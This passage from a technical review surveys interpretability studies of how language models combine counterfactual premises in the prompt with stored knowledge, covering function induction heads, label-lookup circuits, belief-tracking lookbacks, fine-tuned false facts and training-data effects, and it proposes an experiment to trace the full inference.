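Another experiment tested whether the heads carry an operation. Ye and colleagues took the prompt "2=2, 3=", which Gemma should complete with 3, and added the outputs of nine heads, including three weaker ones, from an off-by-one problem. This made the next number, 4, more likely. Among these heads, L39H7 promoted the input plus one, L32H1 promoted all digits larger than the input, and L24H9 suppressed the input itself.

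Logit lens results are consistent with this order. The results for the ordinary and off-by-one prompts diverged only after layer 25, and the score for the off-by-one answer rose sharply after layer 38.

The evidence about what the previous-token heads record is less clear. Removing them restored ordinary addition almost completely, so the model needs them to apply the counterfactual rule. But when Ye and colleagues added their outputs to the simple prompt, the input minus one also became more likely, which the proposed account doesn't predict. The consolidation heads are even harder to explain, because their combined effect favours the ordinary answer.

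The attention heads in the proposed circuit reproduce 78% of the change in the logit difference. With only these heads active, the difference fell from 7.17, its value in the ordinary run, to 0.56. In the full model it fell to −1.26, so the circuit's share is (7.17 − 0.56) / (7.17 + 1.26). Ye and colleagues did not study how MLPs carry out the addition of one.

The study found the same three groups of heads in Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, although the consolidation heads were weaker in Mistral. In Llama-2-7B, the combined effect of the function induction heads was closer to adding two than adding one, which may explain why the model solved only 6% of the single-digit problems.

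### Reuse on other tasks, and where it fails

The six heads found on off-by-one addition also help the model apply other altered rules. Ye and colleagues tested them on adding two to every sum, moving each multiple-choice answer to the next letter (from A to B, for example), shifting letters along the alphabet in a Caesar cipher, and adding in base 8. Removing the heads lowered accuracy under every altered rule and raised the share of ordinary answers. The model kept some accuracy on the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, so other heads contribute there.

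Both Gemma and Llama-3-8B generally did worse as the number added to each sum moved further from zero. However, Gemma did well at adding or subtracting 10, perhaps because it processes numbers digit by digit and only one digit needs to change. On the cipher, Gemma managed shifts of one or two letters in either direction, as well as shifts of 3 and 13, but did poorly on the others.

Base-8 addition shows what happens when the correction depends on a condition. A model can add in base 10 and then adjust the result, but which digits it should adjust depends on the sum. Ye and colleagues gave Gemma 100 problems of each kind, with 32 examples per prompt:

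| Adjustment needed | Example | Correct adjustment | No adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 + 16 = 76 | 93% | 93% |
| Last digit only | 25 + 16: 41 becomes 43 | 14% | 83% |
| Both digits | 13 + 35: 48 becomes 50 | 16% | 68% |

Gemma usually left the base-10 sum unchanged, and it did so every time when the researchers removed the six heads. Much of its overall score on base 8 therefore came from problems with the same answer in both bases. The mechanism can add a small fixed amount, but it is much less reliable when the model must infer both the correction and the condition for applying it.

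A single contradictory example can also interfere with a model's ability to infer a rule. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, models had to infer an arithmetic operation from several examples, one of which used a different operation. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points. When the contradictory example made Qwen3-4B switch from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed that example 81% of the time. Trained probes detected both operations in the early and middle layers, but the logit lens showed a confident choice only in the late layers. These tasks involve no stored answer, so the model was choosing between conflicting examples rather than between context and memory.

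### How a model looks up a label

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how models learn labels from examples, first with labels that have no relevant meaning. Each line of a prompt contains a sentence, an arrow and a label, except the last, where the model must supply the label. For example, complaints might be labeled "bar" and compliments "foo". They studied the base versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with up to 12 examples in two classes.

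Their account distinguishes three parts of attention. A head compares a *query* at the current position with a *key* at each earlier one to decide where to attend, and the content it carries over is the *value*. The numbers below are for Qwen3-4B:

1. About 20 *writer heads* in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the label that follows it. The residual stream at "bar" then contains both the label and the fact that it followed a complaint.
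2. At the final arrow, other heads work out the class of the new sentence.
3. About 90 *reader heads* in the upper layers compare this class with the classes stored at the labels. They attend to the matching labels and copy them to the arrow.
4. Later heads and MLPs turn what the readers collected into scores for the possible answers.
5. About two dozen *brake heads* lower the score of whichever label came most recently.

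Gao and Gao measured each intervention by its effect on the *margin*, which is the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability minus the natural logarithm of the other label's probability. A margin of 2 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, means that the correct label is about 7.4 times as likely as the other.

Researchers separated the effects of labels and classes by changing one at a time. When they swapped the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, 86% of the effect passed through the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29. When they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, 2.35 of the 2.87 nats of effect passed through the keys. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class barely changed the margin. This is good evidence that the model finds a label by the class of its sentence and then copies the label.

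The reader heads work as a group. Removing any one of them reduced performance by at most 0.09 nats, but removing 20 together reduced it by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads had almost no effect. Li and colleagues also found an effect spread across many units when they looked for individual MLP units that favour the answer from a false theory. Resetting the 50 strongest units they found in Qwen3-4B's late layers shifted the preference toward the real answer by only 0.07.

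Removing the 24 brake heads nearly tripled the margin, raising it by 1.39 nats. The brake heads are still useful because the reader heads favour recent examples, and without the brakes the model prefers whichever label came last. Like the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2, the brake heads lower the score of a word from the prompt, which does not require judging whether the word is true.

### The gate

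Qwen3-4B found the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% of the time with two, and 96% with six. Gao and Gao attribute this rise to a signal that indicates whether any label in the prompt has appeared more than once. Without this signal, the reader heads attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, an *attention sink* where heads by default place attention they don't use elsewhere.

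The share of a reader's attention that goes to matching labels is

$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N - n) + c + e^{S}}$$

N is the number of labels, and n is the number that match. L and S are the head's attention scores for a matching label and the sink, and c covers all the other tokens. Scores are relative to a non-matching label, which has a score of 0. Suppose two of four labels match, L = 2, S = 4 and c = 0. The matching labels then get 14.8 / (14.8 + 2 + 54.6), or 21%, of the attention. If the gate lowers S to 1, their share rises to 76%, even though L is unchanged.

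Gao and Gao measured changes of this size. When they added the signal to prompts whose labels never repeated, the sink's score relative to a matching label fell by between 1.75 and 3.65 in three strong readers. The formula also predicted attention on shorter prompts, but it failed on prompts with 18 examples. The gate is much weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, which still gave a label on 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen.

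This gate affects whether the model uses the examples at all. It does not protect against a false rule, because repetition can occur with true or false labels.

### When the labels have meanings of their own

To bring stored knowledge into conflict with the examples, Gao and Gao used real words as labels. Sentences about animals had the label "animal" and sentences about food had "food", or the other way round. The margin always counts the label that follows the examples as correct. Word meaning therefore adds to it with natural labels and subtracts from it with flipped ones, which makes it possible to separate the two influences:

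$$R = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} + M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} - M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}$$

R is the part of the margin that follows the examples, and P is the part that follows word meaning. In Qwen3-4B, the margin was 5.40 nats with the original labels and 0.35 nats with flipped labels, so R is 2.87 and P is 2.52. With flipped labels, the model still slightly favors the answer that fits the examples.

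The reader heads found with arbitrary labels accounted for only part of R. With only the heads identified so far active at the final arrow, Qwen kept about a quarter of R and the other two models just under half. Gao and Gao found another 110 heads in Qwen, many of which also attend to labels in the examples but had mattered little when the labels were arbitrary. With the enlarged set of 189 heads, Qwen kept nearly all of R.

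They conclude that P lies outside this circuit and that word meaning enters in the late layers, where the readers have to outweigh it. One piece of evidence is that removing the remaining late heads raised P by about 2 nats in all three models. These heads had been suppressing the influence of word meaning, so that influence must already have been present when they acted.

Gao and Gao's other evidence is weaker. Removing the MLPs outside a named late group reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and by only 1.1 with arbitrary ones, which they take as a sign that word meaning depends on these MLPs. But the margin was larger with natural labels before the removal, and if both figures are for Qwen3-4B, it fell by about 70% in each case.

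The 189 heads may also support P. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, P was 6.75 nats and persisted when only these heads remained active at the arrow. It fell by about 6 nats when a random set of the same size remained active instead. A role for these heads makes sense because the meaning of "animal" can favour that label only after the information that the sentence is about an animal reaches the arrow, and only attention can carry it there. The results support separate influences from examples and word meaning, but not two fully separate sets of components.

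### What changes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

Gao and Gao repeated the analysis on four sizes of Qwen3 to see why larger models follow flipped labels more readily. All figures are in nats:

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| R, following the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| P, following word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
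| Brakes' hold on word meaning | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

The last row is the sum of the increases in P when the researchers remove each relevant brake head by itself. Models of every size in this family have readers, brakes and a working gate, so the ability to follow flipped labels doesn't require a new component. That ability also increases gradually, unlike the sharp emergence Lu and colleagues described, though the models and measures were different.

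Gao and Gao emphasise that the brakes suppress word meaning more strongly as the flipped-label margin rises. But R and the total effect of the readers also rise with each step up in model size, and four models are too few to show which increase matters most. The suppression also grows roughly in proportion to word meaning's influence. If the effects of single heads simply add up, the brakes remove between 57% and 61% of that influence at every size. R grows faster than P, which is a clearer change.

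Instruction tuning multiplied both R and P by about 2.5 in Qwen3-4B and left their ratio almost unchanged. The model did not show the strong shift toward word meaning that the Flan-PaLM results might have suggested, so this shift probably depends on how developers tune the model.

### Correcting a stored rule or competing with it

In off-by-one addition, Gemma appears to compute the ordinary sum before later attention heads add one to it. Removing six late heads restored the ordinary answer every time, which would not be expected if the examples had replaced addition with a new procedure.

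With flipped labels, two influences compete instead. The model uses its stored knowledge to classify a review as unfavourable, then looks up which label followed unfavourable reviews in the prompt. But the meaning of the label words supports the opposite answer, and the stronger influence determines the output. Liu's finding that upper layers can override a label favoured in the middle layers is consistent with this competition being resolved late.

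Neither mechanism erases the stored rule. Both need some stored knowledge to work, which makes them closer to the Eiffel Tower question than copying "Google" is. But in these tasks the false rule affects the last step, after the model has found the sum or recognised the class. With the premise that Paris is in Italy, the model has to change a fact in the middle of its reasoning and continue from there, so adding a correction to a finished answer would not work.

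## Interventions on chains of inference from a false premise

When the answer is not in the prompt, the model has to derive it in steps. Models often fail at this when a premise is false. Steering them toward the context helps less with arithmetic than with copying. To find out why, researchers change one step of an inference and check whether the later steps change accordingly.

### Changing the middle step directly

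In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) intervened on a chain of inference from a true premise. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could first work out that the state is Texas, or it could rely on a learned direct link from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues approximate the model's MLPs with features that often correspond to single concepts. They then use an *attribution graph* to show which features influence which others on a given prompt. The graph for this prompt contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the path through Texas, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

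The model therefore combined a false middle step with a stored fact that was not in the prompt, which is part of what the Eiffel Tower question requires. But the researchers created the false step by changing the activations, so the experiment doesn't show how a written premise could have the same effect. The example was also selected from the method's successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

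Middle steps of this kind seem to be common. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports features for the middle step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Doubling these features made the correct answer more likely, and setting them to zero made it less likely. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that 72.8% of swaps between all 50 US states in Gemma 2 produced the new state's capital. Some of these swaps changed the features for the city or the capital instead of the state, so the figure doesn't measure how often the middle step alone controls the answer.

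*Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares attribution graphs for a change that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Features that respond to text about places in Paris disappear, and one that promotes "Italy" and "Italians" appears. The premise that Paris is in Italy requires a narrower change, because the model has to keep Paris and replace only France.

### Syllogisms that contradict common sense

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Medium syllogisms whose false premise is in the prompt, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are". The model should prefer "blond" to "people". Both words are in the prompt, so it needs no stored fact, but it must combine the two premises.

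Kim and colleagues first traced a circuit of attention heads on arguments that used letters instead of words, then tested it on arguments written in words. Removing the circuit hurt performance whether the premises were true or false, so it is necessary in both cases. They then kept only the circuit and replaced every other head's output with its average. This restored performance when the premises were true, but not when they contradicted common sense. The researchers attribute the difference to other heads that carry stored beliefs.

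They also changed only the subject, "pilots", which is irrelevant to the choice between "people" and "blond". With letters, the model's preference for the right answer did not change on average. With words, it fell by 0.66 logits, but the effect varied widely between arguments (standard deviation 1.27).

The subject test is good evidence that the content of an argument affects the model's inference, but it doesn't identify the heads responsible. The ablation result is hard to explain as simple interference. If the other heads had only opposed the false conclusion, removing them should have made it more likely. Instead, performance stayed below the full model's, so on balance those heads were helping.

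Experiments on larger models provide more direct evidence that stored beliefs affect logical judgments. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports steering Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B with two vectors, one for how plausible a statement is and one for whether an argument is valid. In some late layers, the plausibility vector changed the models' judgments of validity, and the validity vector changed their judgments of plausibility. Content also influenced answers more strongly in models whose two vectors were more similar.

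In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) moved the representation of a premise along a truth direction in Llama 2 and OLMo models, then checked whether the representation of a statement that depends on the premise moved along the same direction. Their results suggest that the models infer conclusions from premises partly through such directions.

Schouten and colleagues distinguish between treating a premise as true because the prompt asserts it and relying on the model's own estimate of whether it is true. Reasoning from a counterfactual premise requires the first. Their readings also shifted with irrelevant sentences, so a shift alone does not show that the model has drawn an inference.

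### Written reasoning against a stored answer

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, which gives stored knowledge more chances to interfere. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, manipulated the written reasoning and the stored answer separately, using multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly:

- **Written reasoning:** They took the model's own reasoning and added a misleading cue, such as a remark that a reliable expert suggests B. The model then gave its answer.
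- **Stored answer:** They fine-tuned the model to associate the question with a particular wrong answer, then let it reason as usual.

Each manipulation changed some answers in every model. The two were more effective together when they supported the same wrong answer. When they supported different wrong answers, R1-Llama-8B followed the cue 37.8% of the time and gave the fine-tuned answer 38.1% of the time. Larger models resisted both manipulations better, and models trained by reinforcement learning resisted them better than models trained to imitate another model's reasoning.

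To find the heads involved, Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each head's output to predict whether a manipulation would succeed. In R1-Llama-8B, the best predictors were in layers 12 to 16. They then patched the top 5% of heads between the original model and the fine-tuned copy, on mathematics and logic questions where fine-tuning had changed the answer:

| Heads patched | Fine-tuned copy into original: gives the wrong answer | Original into fine-tuned copy: restores the right answer |
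|---|---|---|
| Best predictors | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Random heads | 2.1% | 5.3% |

These heads clearly affect the answer, but they may not choose between reasoning and memory. The activations came from runs that had already produced the answer in question, so the heads could just be carrying that answer. Their location is consistent with either role. In Llama-3.1-8B, on which R1-Llama-8B is based, Minder and colleagues found that layers 12 to 16 determine which source the model uses and that the stored answer arrives in layers 13 to 18.

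Wang and colleagues also split the model's reasoning into steps and inserted "The correct answer is (" after each one to read the logits of the two answers. When the model ended up giving the reasoned answer, the fine-tuned answer's logit started high and fell steadily, while the reasoned answer's logit rose and overtook it. When the model gave the fine-tuned answer, that answer's logit stayed higher throughout.

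The researchers sorted these cases by outcome, which guaranteed the final order of the two answers. The early steps are more informative because they show that the stored answer can lead before the model has done much reasoning. A model that eventually follows a false premise might also favour the stored answer at first.

The written steps can also come from memory. Some models, especially those trained to imitate reasoning, produced a chain of steps leading to the wrong answer they had been fine-tuned to give. Such a chain looks like a derivation, but the model may have selected the answer before writing the steps.

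Here the stored answer is false and the reasoning usually supports the true one, which is the reverse of the conflict a counterfactual premise creates. The cue is also a hint about the answer, so the model can follow it without inferring anything.

### Do stated steps affect the answer?

A model may write a false premise such as "Paris is in Italy" and then answer without using it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested whether models use the steps they write. Each problem lists facts about invented entities and asks for a chain of two to six lookups. The model states the result of each lookup before giving its final answer.

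For each step in the chain of inference, the researchers created a second version of the problem, with one fact changed so that the step gives a different result. They copied the model's activations from where it stated the new result in the second version into its run on the original problem, then let it continue. The test succeeds only if the model reaches the final answer that follows from the new result.

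| Change made in Qwen3-4B | Predicted final answer |
|---|---|
| Patch the stated step, layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch a random position instead | 11.3% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Edit the text of the stated step | 88.2% |

The stated steps therefore strongly affected the answer. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on them less. Its rate was 54.8% overall, falling from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step problems.

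Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the usual test, editing the text, overstates how much a model relies on its stated steps. But a patch at layer 8 is a weaker change than an edit, because later tokens can still attend to the original result in the layers below the patch. This may explain part of the gap between the two methods' effects.

The invented entities, like the invented words in PrOntoQA, make this test a useful baseline for false premises. Researchers could run the same test with steps such as "Paris is in Italy" and attribute any drop in the success rate to stored knowledge, if the problems were otherwise equally difficult.

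### How a model looks up what a character believes

A story character can lack information that the reader has, so a language model has to keep the character's beliefs separate from the story's facts. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in her container, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in Carla's container.

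The model uses a mechanism called the *lookback*, in which it copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to content the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head at the later token finds the address that matches the pointer and retrieves the content stored with the address.

For the question about Carla, this takes four steps:

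1. In layers 20 to 34, the model marks each character and each object as the first or second in the story.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the token for each drink holds the marks of its character and object, along with a mark for the drink's own position.
3. At the last token, the model matches the character and object in the question to those marks and retrieves "second drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
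4. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses "second drink" to retrieve the word "coffee". This is the *answer lookback*.

The best evidence for the last two steps comes from a second story, which reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses different drinks. Its correct answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's state from the run on this story into the run on the original one. The model answered "tea" when they copied it after layer 56, but "beer" when they copied it between layers 34 and 52.

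"Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories, but it is the first drink in the original. The copied state must therefore have carried the position of the answer at that stage, not the word itself. The result was consistent across 80 examples, all of which the model had originally answered correctly.

If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses a third lookup, the *visibility lookback*. The model marks the sentence that states this, and at later tokens it uses the mark to retrieve information about Carla. Prakash and colleagues have only initial evidence of what that information is.

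The binding and answer lookbacks could also handle a fictional premise. "Paris is in Italy" links "Paris" to "Italy" much as the story links a container to a drink, so a later reference to Paris could point back to "Italy". The visibility lookback could help when a premise holds only for one character or within one story.

None of these experiments tested whether a lookback can override stored knowledge, because the model has no stored answer about what is in Carla's container. The question also names the character and the object, whereas the Eiffel Tower question requires the model to recall Paris first.

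### A false fact in the weights

The experiments that come closest to combining override with selective retrieval put the false fact in the model's weights instead of the prompt. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) fine-tuned models on statements such as "Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia", then asked for the official language of her country of citizenship. To answer "Latvian", the model has to override the skater's real country and retrieve a stored fact about Latvia. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered "Latvia", giving the country instead of its language.

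Across three models, fine-tuning taught the new fact almost perfectly, but the models correctly answered only 30% of 213 questions that required a chain of inference from it. They had scored 51% to 54% on the same chains with the original facts.

Shi then replaced the activation at the end of the phrase describing the country with one taken from the original model as it read a neutral sentence of the form "This is about Latvia". On a sentence-completion version of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 55%. Inserting an activation for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The model could therefore perform the second step once it had a usable representation of the new country.

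Training models to produce this representation themselves raised their accuracy to between 62% and 71%. Shi also trained models to produce the activation that occurs when the new fact is in the prompt, but their accuracy was only 25% to 32%, no better than with ordinary fine-tuning.

A counterfactual premise also puts the new fact in the prompt, so this second result suggests that the premise may not change the representation of the country at that position. The model might instead look the country up in the prompt later, as it does in a lookback. But Shi used the activation only as a training target, so the experiment doesn't show how a model answers when it reads the premise.

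### An experiment to trace the whole inference

No published study appears to have traced a circuit in a pretrained model that both overrides one stored fact and retrieves another to complete the inference. Yamin and colleagues called it a critical gap that researchers do not understand how models combine the two.

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) propose that recall and reasoning take place in different layers, which would make the search easier. Their evidence is weak. They used only 60 prompts and describe experiments on a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They attribute reasoning to the later layers, but their cross-validated results list layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning and layers as late as 25 for recall.

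Researchers could test the whole inference with a version of the Eiffel Tower question whose answer is not in the prompt, such as "What is the official language of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" They could then compare two premises that differ only in the city, "Paris is in Italy" and "Berlin is in Italy".

The main intervention would follow Shi's method. At the position where the model recalls that the tower is in Paris, researchers would replace the representation of Paris with one of Berlin. If the model recalls the city and then applies the premise to it, the answers should be:

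| Premise | Normal answer | After replacing Paris with Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| None | French | German |
| Paris is in Italy | Italian | German |
| Berlin is in Italy | French | Italian |

The same replacement moves the answer away from Italian under one premise and toward it under the other. A general tendency to follow or ignore the prompt could not produce both changes. The test should use many landmarks and only facts the model knows. The model should first give all three normal answers correctly without writing out its reasoning.

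Further interventions could then trace the rest of the inference:

1. **Find the country.** Under the premise that Paris is in Italy, replace the representation of Italy with one of Spain at later positions and layers. If the model uses the country as a middle step, the answer should change to Spanish.
2. **Find the override.** Block attention from the question to the premise, starting at different layers. If blocking it only after the model has recalled Paris restores "French", the model probably looks up the premise at that point. If the block has to start earlier, the premise may work by preventing the recall of France, much as Paraselli and colleagues found for questions that name a building.
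3. **Test selectivity.** Remove the components that seem to carry out the override. The answer should return to French, but the model should still know which river flows past the tower.
4. **Test sufficiency.** Keep only the proposed circuit. It should still give Italian when Paris is in Italy and French when Berlin is.
5. **Remove stored knowledge.** Repeat the test with invented places and state every fact in the prompt. Interventions that work here but fail with real places would point to interference from stored knowledge.

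The search should cover MLPs as well as attention heads. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) links two-step questions in GPT-2 Large to MLPs in the early layers and around layers 17 to 22, and to both heads and MLPs near the end. The search should also cover all layers, because *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models complete the steps of an inference in order from lower to higher layers.

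If the answer in the first row stays French after researchers replace Paris with Berlin, the model may be using a direct association between the tower and France. But the answer may also stay the same because the replacement came too late or at the wrong position. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the same replacement changes the answer to other questions about the tower's city.

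## What training makes a model rely on the prompt or on memory

Researchers who study a pretrained model usually have to estimate how often it saw a fact in training. Fouilhé and colleagues, for example, relied on how often each country's name appears in general text. Researchers who train a small model from scratch don't need to estimate, because they write the training text and know which facts it contains, how often each one occurs and whether any document contradicts it. They can also change one property of the text, train a new model and measure the effect. However, a small model trained on artificial text may not behave like a large one trained on the web, so the findings need checking in pretrained models.

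### False premises about an artificial world

Yamin and colleagues used this approach to study questions like the one about the Eiffel Tower. They created a set of entities linked by relations, in which a single fact is one link and a two-step fact combines two:

$$e_1 \xrightarrow{r_1} e_2 \xrightarrow{r_2} e_3$$

In the Eiffel Tower question, e₁ is the tower, e₂ is Paris and e₃ is France. The researchers trained a small transformer on such facts until it answered more than 99% of the two-step questions in a validation set.

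They then fine-tuned the model on two-step questions that each began with a single false fact. A third of these premises affected the first step, a third affected the second, and a third were irrelevant. The table gives real-world equivalents for the question "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?"

| False premise | Step affected | Right answer | Accuracy during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | First | Italy | Poor, then good |
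| Paris is in Italy | Second | Italy | High, then falling |
| New York is in Canada | Neither | France | Never good |

A premise about the second step should be the hardest to use. The model has to recall that the tower is in Paris before it can identify "Paris is in Italy" as relevant, and early enough for later layers to apply the premise.

Yet accuracy on these questions was high early in fine-tuning, because the right answer always appears in the premise. The model had learned to repeat the last entity it was given. This shortcut produces "Italy" for the premise about Paris, but "Rome" and "Canada" for the other two.

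The later results would fit a different shortcut, in which the model treats every premise as replacing the first step and looks up the country of the entity the premise ends with. That works for the Rome premise but fails for the others. Yamin and colleagues conclude more generally that the model can combine a premise with stored knowledge but doesn't learn when the premise is relevant. The answers to the questions about the first step are not in the prompt, which supports the claim that the model can combine the two.

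*LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that this kind of fine-tuning often damages stored knowledge. The failures with irrelevant premises are consistent with such damage, because those questions require only stored facts. But a model that still had the facts could also fail by wrongly applying the premise. Only questions without a premise can distinguish between the two explanations.

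The model had difficulty only when it had to override some facts and keep others. In one control, every premise in the fine-tuning data was irrelevant, and the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, so the new prompt format was not the problem. In another, it was fine-tuned to write out both steps of ordinary facts and reached 100%, so writing out two steps was not the problem either.

### Adding false premises to pretraining

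The model did much better when Yamin and colleagues included counterfactual examples in its pretraining data, covering 20% of the links. Accuracy approached 100% on even the worst of the three question types, and it rose faster when a special token marked the counterfactual examples.

A small transformer can therefore learn both override and selective retrieval, so its failure after fine-tuning isn't due to a limit of the architecture. However, the earlier version of the paper reports that the model learned ordinary facts more slowly. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of example may push the weights in conflicting directions, but they did not test this.

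The evidence from large models is mixed. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on counterfactual questions about cause and effect lowered its accuracy with irrelevant premises, as in the small model, but fine-tuning GPT-4o raised it. Deployed models also tend to make the opposite mistake and do worst when a premise contradicts what they know. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to training for factual accuracy. Adding false premises to pretraining has been shown to help only in the small model.

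### Counterfactual questions with no stored answer

Transformers can also learn to answer counterfactual questions when the prompt supplies everything they need. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained models on sequences of number pairs that follow the rule

$$y = \beta x + u$$

The slope β is the same throughout a prompt, while the noise u differs from pair to pair. The prompt ends by selecting one pair and asking what y would have been if x had been different. Suppose β is 2 and the selected pair is (3, 7). The noise must be 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, so if x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. In general, the answer is

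$$y^{\text{CF}} = y + \beta\,(x^{\text{CF}} - x)$$

The prompt doesn't state β, so the model has to estimate it from the pairs. The task therefore reduces to copying the selected pair and estimating a function. Miller and colleagues prove that a similar reduction holds for any rule in which x and y determine the noise, including rules that multiply by the noise.

A 12-layer transformer came close to the lowest possible error. Three kinds of recurrent network also learned the task but needed more examples in the prompt. Spreading a fixed total of eight attention heads over more layers reduced the error, as did more varied training data.

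Transformers without MLPs learned the task, but transformers without attention did not. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that counterfactual reasoning emerges in attention. However, a transformer without attention can't move information between positions, so it would fail any task that depends on earlier parts of the prompt.

Each prompt in these experiments has its own slope and noise, so the weights can hold a method for finding the answer but not the answer itself. The hypothetical x replaces a number in the prompt, so the model has no stored fact to override, as with the invented words in PrOntoQA. The results show that transformers can learn to work out the consequences of a hypothetical change, but not that they can do so when the change contradicts stored knowledge.

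### Repetition, errors and rare facts

Most models learn to use both the prompt and their memory without special training on false premises. Kim, Kim and colleagues studied which properties of ordinary text make this possible (*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, 2025). They trained eight-layer transformers on biographies of 50,000 invented people, which gave each person's date and city of birth, university and subject of study.

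They tested whether a model could recall facts about these people, and whether it could read facts about new people from the prompt. They also gave it false biographies of people it knew, to see whether it would follow the prompt or its memory.

| Training text | Recalls facts | Reads about new people | Answer in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph per person in each document | Yes | No | Stored |
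| Two paragraphs per person | Yes | Yes | Context |
| Two paragraphs, 1% errors | Yes | 31.5% by the end | Stored |
| Two paragraphs, 1% errors, some people much more common | Mainly common people | 84.0% by the end | Stored for common people, context for rare ones |

Repetition teaches a model to read from the prompt because the model can predict the second paragraph about a person by copying from the first. Each document mixed paragraphs about three people to keep the models from copying without regard to the person. The models learned to copy before they learned the facts. They then kept following the prompt when it conflicted with their stored knowledge, even though they gave the correct stored answer a probability of 99.8% when the prompt contained no biography.

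Kim and colleagues replaced 1% of the facts in the earlier paragraphs with random ones and left the later paragraphs correct. This made the model rely more on memory. They argue that the errors limit how accurate copying can be, so the model does better by relying on recall once recall becomes more accurate than copying.

The way they added the errors may also explain why 1% was enough. Training text without errors never contradicts itself, so it gives the model no evidence about whether to trust the context or its memory when the two conflict. Once errors are added, an earlier paragraph sometimes contradicts a fact the model has learned, and the learned fact is still the right prediction for the later paragraph, so the model can learn to treat contradictions as mistakes. A user who writes "Suppose Paris is in Italy" wants the model to accept the contradiction, and nothing in this training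 text teaches it to recognise such a request. The special token in Yamin and colleagues' pretraining data gave their model that kind of signal.

As the model came to rely on memory, the errors also made it worse at finding answers in the prompt about people it had never seen. Its attention moved from the answer to the person's name, although it had no stored facts about that person.

Uneven frequencies prevented much of this loss. In the last row of the table, a person's frequency is proportional to 1/r, where r is their rank, so the most common person appears 100 times as often as the hundredth. The model can't memorise the rare people well, so it still has to get their facts from the prompt. With 5% errors, uneven frequencies raised accuracy on new people from 16.8% to 63.9%. But uneven frequencies alone did not make the model prefer well-known stored facts. Without errors, it mostly followed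 the prompt, however confident it was in the stored answer.

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) proposed that when some classes are more common than others, a model can learn the common ones in its weights and still learn from context because of the rare ones. The study used classification tasks, and its models did not keep both abilities when all classes were equally common.

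The training text also changed how much intervening on context heads affected a model's answers. Kim and colleagues tested two models trained on text that mentioned some people more often than others, using questions about the frequently mentioned people. In the model trained on text without errors, switching off the context heads cut context answers from 69.5% to 7%. The model trained on text with 1% errors gave 1.75% context answers before any intervention, and doubling the heads' output raised this to 17.5%. A weak effect from scaling context heads may therefore reflect a model's training, even if the researchers have found the right heads.

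### Checking the pattern in pretrained models

Pythia's developers released copies of the model from many stages of its training, so Kim and colleagues could check whether it developed in the same order. They gave real countries false capitals to create conflicts between the prompt and the model's stored knowledge, and used made-up countries to test reading from the prompt.

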